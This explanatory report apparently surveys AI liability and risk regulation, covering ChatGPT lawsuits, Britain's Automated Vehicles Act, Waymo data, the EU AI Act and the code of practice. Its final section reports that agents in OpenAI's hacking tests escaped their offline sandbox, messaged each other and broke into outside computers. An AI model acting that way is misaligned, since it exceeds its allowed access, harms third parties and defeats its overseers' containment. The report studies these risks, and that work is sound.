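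Agreeableness is harder to isolate than a missing safeguard, because it comes from training and affects every conversation. Lines quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this when it withdrew a late April 2025 update, about a month after Lines's suicide attempt, so it was not describing the version he had used. But the withdrawal shows that the company could notice and reduce excessive agreeableness, which supports the claim that a less agreeable design was feasible.

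### When a user harms someone else

The family of a victim of the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. One of the family's eight claims is negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who lends a dangerous object, such as a car, to a person they should know is unfit to use it.

OpenAI has asked the court to throw out the case. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

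The outcome depends largely on how the court describes the risk. OpenAI's argument concerns one man's plan, which the company may have had no reason to suspect. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied in *Garcia*, the question is instead whether an activity creates a general and foreseeable risk that the defendant can control. Among hundreds of millions of users, a few will almost certainly be planning violence, and OpenAI could foresee that without knowing who they were.

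The family does not have to show that the victim used ChatGPT, because Florida extends strict liability to bystanders whose injuries the maker could foresee. But the two video game cases, in which plaintiffs blamed killings on ideas in a product, favor OpenAI. The family could answer that a game shows every player much the same story, while a chatbot responds to what each person writes. That answer will be strong if the logs show that the gunman described his plan, and much weaker if he only asked general questions.

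A duty to act on such conversations would require OpenAI to monitor private messages more closely and decide which ones to report to the police. The company would sometimes report people who were only writing fiction or venting anger.

Another federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI had argued that a related lawsuit in the California courts should take priority. Seeborg's ruling let the federal case continue alongside the state one, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

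### The lawsuits by nine states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Rinkerman (2026) calls this the first such lawsuit by a state and notes that Florida's attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed similar lawsuits on October 14.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They point to the company's assurances to parents and to the app's age ratings of 12 and 13. They say ChatGPT has encouraged violence and suicide and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

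In a deception claim, the court compares the product with what the company said about it. The states therefore don't need to propose a safer design, and they can combine harms from many uses. Bernard and Hendrix mention poor tax advice, which would rarely cost one person enough to justify a product liability case. If OpenAI called ChatGPT trustworthy in general, a court can consider evidence from all these uses.

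But this approach lets the company choose its own standard. OpenAI could avoid future claims of this kind by promising less, without making ChatGPT any safer.

### One harm, one group and one feature

The ChatGPT cases suggest a way to apply a design test to a product with no fixed use. The plaintiff identifies one kind of harm, one group of users and one feature. In Lines's case, these are attempted suicide, adults in a mental health crisis, and the model's tendency to agree with delusions. A jury can then ask whether a less agreeable model would have protected such people, and what other users would have lost. It doesn't need to assess how well GPT-4o performs unrelated tasks.

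The verdict would be just as narrow. A win for Lines would not show that GPT-4o is unsafe for planning meals, and the model could still be dangerous for children or for people who rely on its medical advice if OpenAI wins. No number of such verdicts would establish that the whole model is safe, because the next plaintiff can always allege a different harm.

A verdict may also apply only to one version of the model. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose family joined the San Francisco cases in October, died in April 2026, almost two years after GPT-4o came out. If he was using a later model, a finding against GPT-4o would not decide his family's case, and their lawyers would have to show that the newer model had the same flaw.

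Even a narrow claim is expensive to litigate. For the first eight cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 people from the company, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Families can share much of this work when their cases are coordinated.

Some plaintiffs want a court to judge frontier AI as a whole. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their suit relies on a California statute about business practices rather than on product liability, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A design claim would have suited them badly because they object to building more powerful models at all, so they have no alternative version of the product to show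 a jury.

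## Comparison with a careful driver: the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Someone who sues over a product's design usually has to point to a safer version of it. A regulator can instead compare a machine with the person who would otherwise do the job. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does this for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. It tells the government to write safety principles with two aims:

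1. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".
2. British roads should be safer with these vehicles than they would be without them.

A fleet could achieve the first aim without the second if, for example, its cars drove carefully but mostly replaced bus trips, which are safer still.

### How Britain will authorize a vehicle

A vehicle must first pass the Act's self-driving test, which requires it to be able to travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", so the definition depends on the safety principles for what counts as acceptable.

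The transport secretary decides whether a vehicle passes the test in specified locations and circumstances. A car might pass on motorways in dry weather and fail everywhere else. A company must take general responsibility for keeping each authorized vehicle up to standard. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorization if the vehicle breaks a traffic rule, breaches a condition or no longer passes the test. A single traffic offense is enough to allow this, even if the fleet crashes less often than human drivers do.

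As of December 2026 the government cannot authorize any vehicle under the Act, because both Houses of Parliament must first approve the statement of safety principles, which exists only as a draft. Lightwood (2026), a minister, announced in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would consult on the draft until September and put a final version to Parliament in 2027. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

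Companies planned to start driverless passenger services in London sooner, under a separate permit that requires the consent of the city's transport authority. No European city had such a service when the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) came out in October. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's more complex roads.

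### What "careful and competent" means

The Act allows a standard above that of careful and competent drivers, but under the draft, vehicles need only match them. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) argues that this is already better than average, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It also argues that nobody has defined a measurable level above "careful and competent", and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that never get tired.

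The draft contains ten principles, most of which describe good driving. Vehicles should obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards, slow down in bad weather and take particular care around people such as cyclists and children. The government considered a numerical target, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it for now. British trials are too small to produce statistically reliable results, and crash figures are available only after the decision to authorize a vehicle.

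Examiners can test behavior before a vehicle goes on sale, which is an advantage. But the government assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as those drivers do. It will have to check this assumption in the annual reports the Act requires. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions and objective metrics in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

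### Two other standards

The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under ISO 26262, its international standard for vehicle electronics, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. This definition doesn't depend on a comparison with a human driver, so it also works for a battery or an airbag. But it doesn't specify how much risk is reasonable.

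*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains how American regulators fill that gap. The regulators decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing much the same factors as a jury applying the risk-utility test. They apply this standard to one feature at a time, usually by seeking a recall after complaints. A draft United Nations regulation, which Britain wants to follow, combines the standard with the comparison to a driver. A manufacturer would have to present a safety case showing that its system is free from unreasonable risk, and the system would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

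French railways use a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "at least as good overall", which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the comparable system it replaces. Because the comparison covers the whole system, engineers can accept slightly more danger from the doors, for example, if better signals reduce the danger elsewhere by at least as much. Nobody has to decide afresh how much risk is acceptable, because passengers already live with the risk of the old system.

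The French rule works well when the old system is safe, but it would be a weak standard for roads. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, estimates that 16,750 people died in crashes in the first half of 2026. The British standard is stricter because it leaves the worst drivers out of the comparison.

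### Why a better average may not be enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, think that a self-driving fleet should cause less harm than human drivers, but that this alone does not make it acceptable. Total harm can fall even as risk shifts from one group to another. In one of their hypothetical examples, road deaths fall by half, but everyone who still dies is a child getting on or off a school bus.

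Their second objection concerns the duty of care. A driver who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian is negligent, even after forty years without a crash. Saving 1,000 lives, they argue, does not excuse someone for killing one person. They want the law to treat a computer driver the same way and hold its manufacturer responsible. Their proposal resembles ordinary negligence law, which compares the defendant's conduct on one occasion with a reasonable person's.

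Koopman and Widen also warn that the comparison can be unfair. A new self-driving car on city streets in good weather may look safe compared with average drivers, who have older cars and also drive on icy country roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. New cars also tend to have automatic emergency braking. If this braking prevents more crashes than the computer driver causes, the car can be safer than average even though a human would drive the same car more safely.

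Supporters of early release answer that delay causes avoidable deaths. A 2017 RAND Corporation study argued for allowing self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers, without waiting until they are nearly perfect. Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can measure a 10% reduction in deaths in the first years of a new fleet. Their reply is persuasive while there is little evidence, but less so once a fleet has clearly reduced deaths, because keeping it off the road would then lead to more deaths.

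In most such cases the regulator can insist on a repair without banning the fleet. Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars in 2022 because their software let them roll through stop signs. A new danger is harder to deal with when engineers cannot remove it without also losing the safety benefit. Under the British draft, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which addresses part of this problem.

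### How many miles are enough?

Even ordinary drivers rarely kill anyone, so a fleet must drive a very long way to show that it is safer. Suppose human drivers cause r deaths per mile. A fleet that was just as dangerous would cause r × m deaths, on average, in m miles. The chance that it would cause none at all is e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when r × m is about 3. A fleet with no deaths therefore needs about

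m = 3 / r

miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is safer than the human drivers. The American rate in the first half of 2026 was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 294 million miles. One death raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7.

| Compared with | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| American drivers, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million | 465 million |
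| Careful American drivers, assuming half that rate | 0.51 | 588 million | 930 million |
| British drivers, using a 2022 source | 0.52 | 576 million | 911 million |

A stricter comparison takes more miles of driving to test. This makes the British standard difficult to test using deaths, because nobody knows the death rate of careful drivers and a fleet would need even more miles to show that it beats that rate. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates would produce a result sooner.

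### The record of a large driverless fleet

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from human drivers' crash records over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

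These figures address some of Koopman and Widen's concerns. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93% and crashes that injured cyclists fell by 86%, so the company's data show no sign that risk has shifted to these groups. An insurance study covering 25 million miles found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo even when it compared the fleet only with newer cars, so better equipment does not explain most of the difference.

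Waymo's figures come from a comparison with everyone who drives in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. The British draft says that comparisons should use sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers, so these figures alone would not show that Waymo meets that standard. In its own tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. It cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

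The figures also exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. Its summary figures therefore do not show which column of the table applies.

Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports a less favorable result from an independent study, in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. The two results can both be right because they measure different kinds of crash over different periods.

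Software updates cause a further difficulty. Quartz (2026) put the fleet's total at just over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, a new version of the software would take almost a year and a half to cover 294 million miles on its own. Waymo combines all versions in its figures, which is reasonable if each update is small. AI developers often replace a model in less than a year and a half, and the new model may behave quite differently from the old one.

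### Comparing AI with a competent professional

Waymo can make this comparison because its cars do one task in a defined area, where the police have long recorded human crashes and serious injuries are easy to count. A general-purpose model has no single task or area, so nobody can compare the whole model with a person in this way, though some of its uses come close. Koopman and Widen suggest that their criteria could be a template for other automation that affects a person's ability to meet a duty of care, which would include much professional work.

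| Use of AI | Human for comparison | Harm to count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a particular kind of scan | Radiologist | Missed disease | Confirming who was really ill |
| Medical advice in a chat | Family doctor | Injuries after bad advice | The developer rarely learns what happened to the patient |
| Writing code | Professional programmer | Security flaws and lost data | Some flaws stay hidden for years |
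| Tax advice | Accountant | Penalties and overpaid tax | The rules differ by country and change often |
| Company for a lonely person | Perhaps a friend | Dependence or distress | Friends have no professional standard or accident record |

A similar test could be applied to chatbots that give medical advice, although it would have problems too. Suppose that competent doctors give dangerous advice once in 10,000 consultations (an invented figure). By the same formula as for cars, a chatbot would have to give 30,000 answers without a dangerous one to show that it was at least as safe. If a doctor took five minutes to check each answer, the checking would take 2,500 hours, which a large company could easily afford. Researchers could also ask competent doctors the same questions and measure how often their advice is dangerous, whereas Waymo can make the equivalent comparison with careful drivers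 only in simulation.

Such a test would measure bad answers, though, many of which would never injure anyone. It would also leave out what a doctor learns by examining a patient. The average could also hide the problems that worry Koopman and Widen. A chatbot might make fewer mistakes than doctors overall but more with patients who write in a second language, or it might occasionally recommend a lethal dose that no competent doctor would prescribe. A medical version of the British standard would need separate results for different groups of patients, and a rule that some errors are unacceptable however good the average is.

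The Act's two aims can also conflict if applied to medicine. Many people ask a chatbot for medical advice because they cannot see a doctor, and one that is somewhat worse than a doctor may still be much better than no advice. Such a chatbot would fail the first aim, matching a careful and competent human, even though it might meet the second by improving public health. Parliament could require both for cars because most people who do without a robotaxi can travel another way.

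A company can compare an AI coding agent with its own programmers by counting the security flaws and failures each causes on similar jobs. This works best while the agent does a programmer's work at roughly a programmer's scale. If it writes a hundred times as much code, it can meet the standard for each job and still do far more harm in total, just as a growing fleet of aircraft can have more accidents while staying within a limit per flight hour. Because every copy of a model has the same faults, many copies may also fail at the same time. Koopman and Widen warn of the same danger from a faulty software update that reaches every car in a fleet.

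The comparison fails for abilities that no human has. Suppose a model can search every widely used program for security flaws in one night. No careful and competent person has done this, so there is no record of how often such a person causes harm. A security expert who examines one program a month is a poor substitute, because much of the danger comes from the model's speed and reach. The expert's record also reflects limits unrelated to care, such as the need to sleep.

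For such a model, a regulator would have to apply something like the Act's second aim and ask whether people are safer with the model than without it. AI developers ask a narrower version of this question when they estimate how much risk a model adds beyond that from existing tools. But Britain can check its answer every year against road statistics, and there are no equivalent statistics for such a model. One serious attack could also do more damage than years of small improvements prevent.

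## Acceptable remaining risk: the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

A comparison with a careful driver works only where people already do the job. The EU AI Act of 2024 has a broader test, which requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". The wording comes from European rules on medical devices.

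### "As far as possible"

European law requires the makers of medical devices to reduce risks "as far as possible". According to *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), device makers had been using an international standard, ISO 14971, that treated this phrase much like ALARP and so let them take cost into account. The European Commission took the phrase literally and objected in 2010. A later European edition of the standard required companies to reduce every risk as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

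This rule has no obvious stopping point, since an engineer can nearly always add one more alarm or run one more test. The organizations that certify medical devices said they were unsure "where to stop reducing risk". Companies still weighed costs, but the rule gave them a reason to hide the calculation from the people who checked their work. Some consultants advised companies that wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document.

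Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" precautions as evidence that a company had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think that for medical devices "state of the art" means something close to current good practice in the industry. A rule that sounded stricter than ALARP therefore ended up relying on industry custom, which Hand had refused to treat as conclusive in *The T.J. Hooper*.

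### The argument over reasonableness

The Commission used the same phrase in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but left out a definition that had since been added to the medical device rules. Under that definition, a company doesn't have to reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between the device's benefits and risks. For example, surgeons use electrosurgical units to cut tissue with an electric current. A unit with too little power to cut would be less dangerous but useless, so the manufacturer doesn't have to reduce its power that far.

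Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the Act to require reasonable precautions instead. A company would ask whether a precaution is worth its cost, whether it makes the system less useful, and whether the risk is large enough to justify the effort. These are the considerations in the Hand formula, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino would give safety extra weight. They suggested ALARP as a compromise. They argue that companies will weigh costs whatever the law says, so it is better to make them do it openly.

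They also discuss the serious objection that a company's engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk of unfair rejection a hiring tool may impose on job applicants, because that is a political question. The company also saves money whenever it resolves a doubt in its own favor. A demand to reduce risk "as far as possible" at least signals that regulators will not tolerate recklessness.

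They answer that the strict wording still requires political judgments, and leaves them either to the committees that write technical standards or to the leading companies whose practice becomes the state of the art. The committees' members come mostly from industry and have little experience with human rights. As for the companies, Google announced in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, because it was worried about competition from OpenAI. If the legal standard follows such companies' practice, it can fall when they rush to compete.

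This is a good argument against the Commission's wording, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. For that, Fraser and Bello y Villarino relied on guidance from regulators and on giving the people affected a say.

### What the final Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the Act sets the rules for risk management. The Commission, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the European Parliament each had its own draft.

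| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks must the company manage? | Known and foreseeable ones | Those most likely to occur that it can reasonably mitigate | Reasonably foreseeable ones | Known and reasonably foreseeable ones that it can reasonably mitigate |
| How far must it reduce them by design? | As far as possible | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
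| What must be true of the remaining risk? | Judged acceptable | Judged acceptable | Reasonably judged acceptable | Judged acceptable |
| Does the article provide for outside experts and stakeholders? | No | No | Yes, when relevant | No |

The final version, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9* and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9*, combines the Council's limit on which risks count with the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible". It omits the Parliament's "reasonably" before "judged" and its provision for outside experts and stakeholders. Legislators accepted much of the case for reasonableness but dropped one of the safeguards against self-serving judgments.

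"Technically feasible" could be as strict as "as far as possible", since engineers can do many things that no sensible company would pay for. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred it mainly because the Commission had no history of reading it literally. They thought it would be workable only if read with the surrounding references to reasonableness. The final article has some of these references. A company must manage only risks that it can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and must strike "an appropriate balance" in doing so. Cost therefore probably counts, though a court may have to confirm this.

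Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. A company that has done everything feasible can still fail if too much danger is left. Article 9 could therefore block a system that nobody knows how to make safer, even though that system would pass under ALARP alone. But this protection is weakened because Article 9 covers only risks that a company can reasonably mitigate. Read literally, that limit excludes dangers that nobody knows how to reduce. A court could still count those dangers by relying on the separate requirement that the system's overall remaining risk be acceptable.

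Article 9 does not specify how much remaining risk is acceptable or who decides. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the company itself checks that its system complies. Outside organizations check some biometric systems and many regulated products, such as medical devices. Regulators can disagree with a company's judgment later, but they have no figure like HSE's 1 in 10,000 to compare it with.

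### The postponed dates

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's four tiers of risk: minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, or as a safety component in certain products.

Companies were due to start complying in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Without the standards, companies have little official guidance on when they can stop reducing a risk.

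Systems already on the market when the new rules start to apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Developers change AI systems often, so many systems will lose this exemption quickly. But some developers might put off a safety improvement that would count as a significant change, to keep the exemption.

The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit Article 9's duties where existing product rules give at least equal protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify these cases. If they include medical devices, AI in those devices could partly return to being governed by the rules that Article 9 was based on.

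### The duties for general-purpose models

Article 9 depends on a system's intended purpose, so it suits a tool for sorting job applications but not the general-purpose model underneath. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heaviest for models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

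The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. CSET points out that the Act leaves unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice.

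A 2025 code of practice fills in the details. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the Act. The experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the computing threshold within a few years.

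### How a developer decides under the code

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter in full. A developer that signs the code goes through these steps:

1. It lists the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.
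2. It works out how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. It defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of ability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer also describes the safeguards needed at each tier and forecasts when its models will reach the next one.
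4. It adds a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail.
5. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
6. If any of them is not, it must not proceed until it has fixed the problem. Depending on the situation, it holds the model back, restricts access to it or withdraws it, adds safeguards, and then repeats the assessment.
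7. It sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer valid.

To illustrate the safety margin with invented figures, suppose a developer sets a cyberattack tier at a 50% success rate in simulated attacks on a company network, and its new model succeeds in 38% of attempts. Outside users have raised earlier models' success rates by up to 15 percentage points within months of release by connecting them to better tools. The new model could therefore reach 53%, so the developer should treat it as already in that tier. If it had scored 30%, the same margin would put it at 45%, below the tier.

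The margin must also allow for safeguards that someone circumvents or that are not running, as with Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

None of these steps sets how much risk is acceptable. The developer chooses the tiers, and its safety margin only has to be "appropriate". Developers also choose their own thresholds under California's SB 53, but a signatory to the European code must justify its choice to a regulator. That requirement is an effective check only if the regulator has enough experts to challenge the justification. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

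The AI Office also does not have to approve a model before release, whereas a self-driving car in Britain will need authorization first. The developer normally has to give the office the report by the release date, but can send a short version first and the rest up to 15 working days later.

The code handles changes in a model's abilities better than most legal tests do. A developer must update its report if it gives the model new tools, if people start using the model in very different ways, or if a serious incident casts doubt on the original assessment. If a planned change to the model would undermine the developer's explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable, the developer must redo the assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must usually send an update every six months even if nothing has gone wrong.

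"State of the art" is also stricter in the code than in the rules for medical devices. The code uses it to mean the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. The Commission's draft request for standards on high-risk AI defined it as a developed stage of technical capability, which need not include the latest research. A method that only one leading laboratory uses might therefore count as state of the art for a frontier model but not for a hiring tool.

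### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, and order companies to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and can fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

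The AI Office prefers to start by talking with developers. Before August 2026, it was holding technical discussions with them about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the European Commission expected these discussions to continue or intensify.

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

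Signing the code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act, either. Under the Omnibus, a company can rely on a code that officials have assessed as adequate, but following it creates no legal presumption of compliance. If a signatory set its risk tiers far too high, the AI Office could still find that the company had failed to mitigate systemic risks as the Act requires.

### What companies do at a threshold

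The code's tiers resemble the capability thresholds many developers had already set for themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the code with the frameworks five companies had in force in November 2025. Companies revise these frameworks often, so some details have since changed.

| Company and framework | What happens when a model reaches a threshold |
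|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | The company applies a defined set of safeguards against misuse and theft |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | At "High", it needs sufficient safeguards before release; at "Critical", it also needs them during development |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | It plans safeguards and reviews a safety case before release |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | It withholds a high-risk model until it has reduced the risk, and stops developing a critical-risk one |
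| xAI, Risk Management Framework | It compares some test results with fixed limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests |

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Marta Ziosi and colleagues distinguish thresholds that work as tripwires, such as Meta's, from those that work as ladders, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A company stops when it reaches a tripwire, while on a ladder it can continue once it has added the safeguards for the next level. Tripwires are easier for outsiders to check, but ladders give a company more reason to invent better safeguards, since these allow it to release the model.

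Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies often leave out the safety margin that the code requires. In the invented example, a developer without a margin would treat a model that scored 38% as safely below the tier. A signatory might include a margin in its confidential report to the AI Office, but the public could not check whether it is large enough.

### Why capability stands in for risk

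Developers use capability thresholds mainly because capabilities are easier to test than risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that the code's tiers commit a company in advance, as a risk threshold would.

A model's capability is a hazard, but the risk also depends on who can use the model. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify when nobody has tied a threshold to a particular kind of accident. If a company hasn't worked out how criminals would use a model, it can't say whether a filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests is enough.

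The code partly corrects this by requiring developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm as well as test the model's abilities. Developers may also include risk estimates when they define a tier. But an estimate such as "moderate" adds little unless the developer explains what it means.

Capability is a particularly poor guide to harms such as discrimination. A weak model can treat job applicants as unfairly as a strong one, so a company that acted only when a model reached a certain level of capability would miss the problem. For risks outside the four compulsory ones, the code lets developers use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a limit on differences in error rates between groups of applicants would be more useful than a tier based on how well the model writes.

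The developer must also judge the model's overall risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is little research on how to do this for frontier AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could add the risk of a biological attack to that of widespread manipulation. The French railway rule lets engineers offset an increase in one danger with a reduction in another. A signatory to the code cannot do this if it leaves any one risk unacceptable, because each systemic risk must be acceptable on its own.

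### Marginal risk

Many developers also argue that marginal risk, the risk their own model adds, is what matters. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies measure it against several baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

The choice of comparison can decide the result. Suppose researchers ask people without training to complete a harmless task that resembles one step in making a weapon. With only a search engine, 2% succeed, compared with 6% using a competitor's model and 6.5% using the new model (these figures are invented). The new model adds 4.5 percentage points over the search engine, but only 0.5 over the competitor's model.

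There is a good case for using the smaller figure. If people can already download the competitor's model, nobody can take it back, and withholding the new one would prevent only the extra half point. It would also deprive everyone else of the new model's benefits. The Hand formula likewise counts only the harm a precaution would prevent.

The code itself applies this reasoning to model theft. A developer doesn't have to meet the code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

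Ziosi and colleagues' main objection is that the baseline moves. Citing earlier work by Alaga and Chen, they compare the result to a frog in slowly heating water, because total risk rises but no single step is large enough to cause alarm. If companies in the example released ten more models, each with a success rate half a percentage point higher than the one before, the rate would reach 11.5%, almost six times the rate with a search engine, although every company could truthfully say that its own model had added very little.

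Supporters of marginal risk can point to the French railway rule, which also takes an existing system as its baseline. But that rule allows no overall increase in risk, so risk cannot build up over successive systems. The new railway system also replaces the old one, whereas a new AI model usually adds to those already in use.

A competitor's model that runs on the competitor's own servers is also a questionable baseline, because the competitor could still add safeguards or withdraw it. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions help, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.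 If two companies had such a clause, each could use the other's weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own.

The code lets a developer skip some duties, such as outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. But the developer must know the reference model's architecture and safeguards in detail, which rules out most competitors' models. The new model's scores on relevant tests must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. These increases could still add up if each new model became the reference for the next.

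A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before a certain date, would show the total increase in risk. A company could still use marginal risk to show how much difference its own decision makes, while a regulator tracked the total. The AI Office is well placed to do this because it receives reports from several of the largest developers. Under the code, though, each developer only has to show that the risks from its own model are acceptable.

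## General-purpose agents under each test: the intrusions of July 2026

To find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a developer has to test it, often with some safeguards switched off. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) had broken into other organizations' computers during such tests.

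### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The agents had to find weaknesses in software supplied for the test and use them to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI (2026) gave a first account on July 21, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller one in August.

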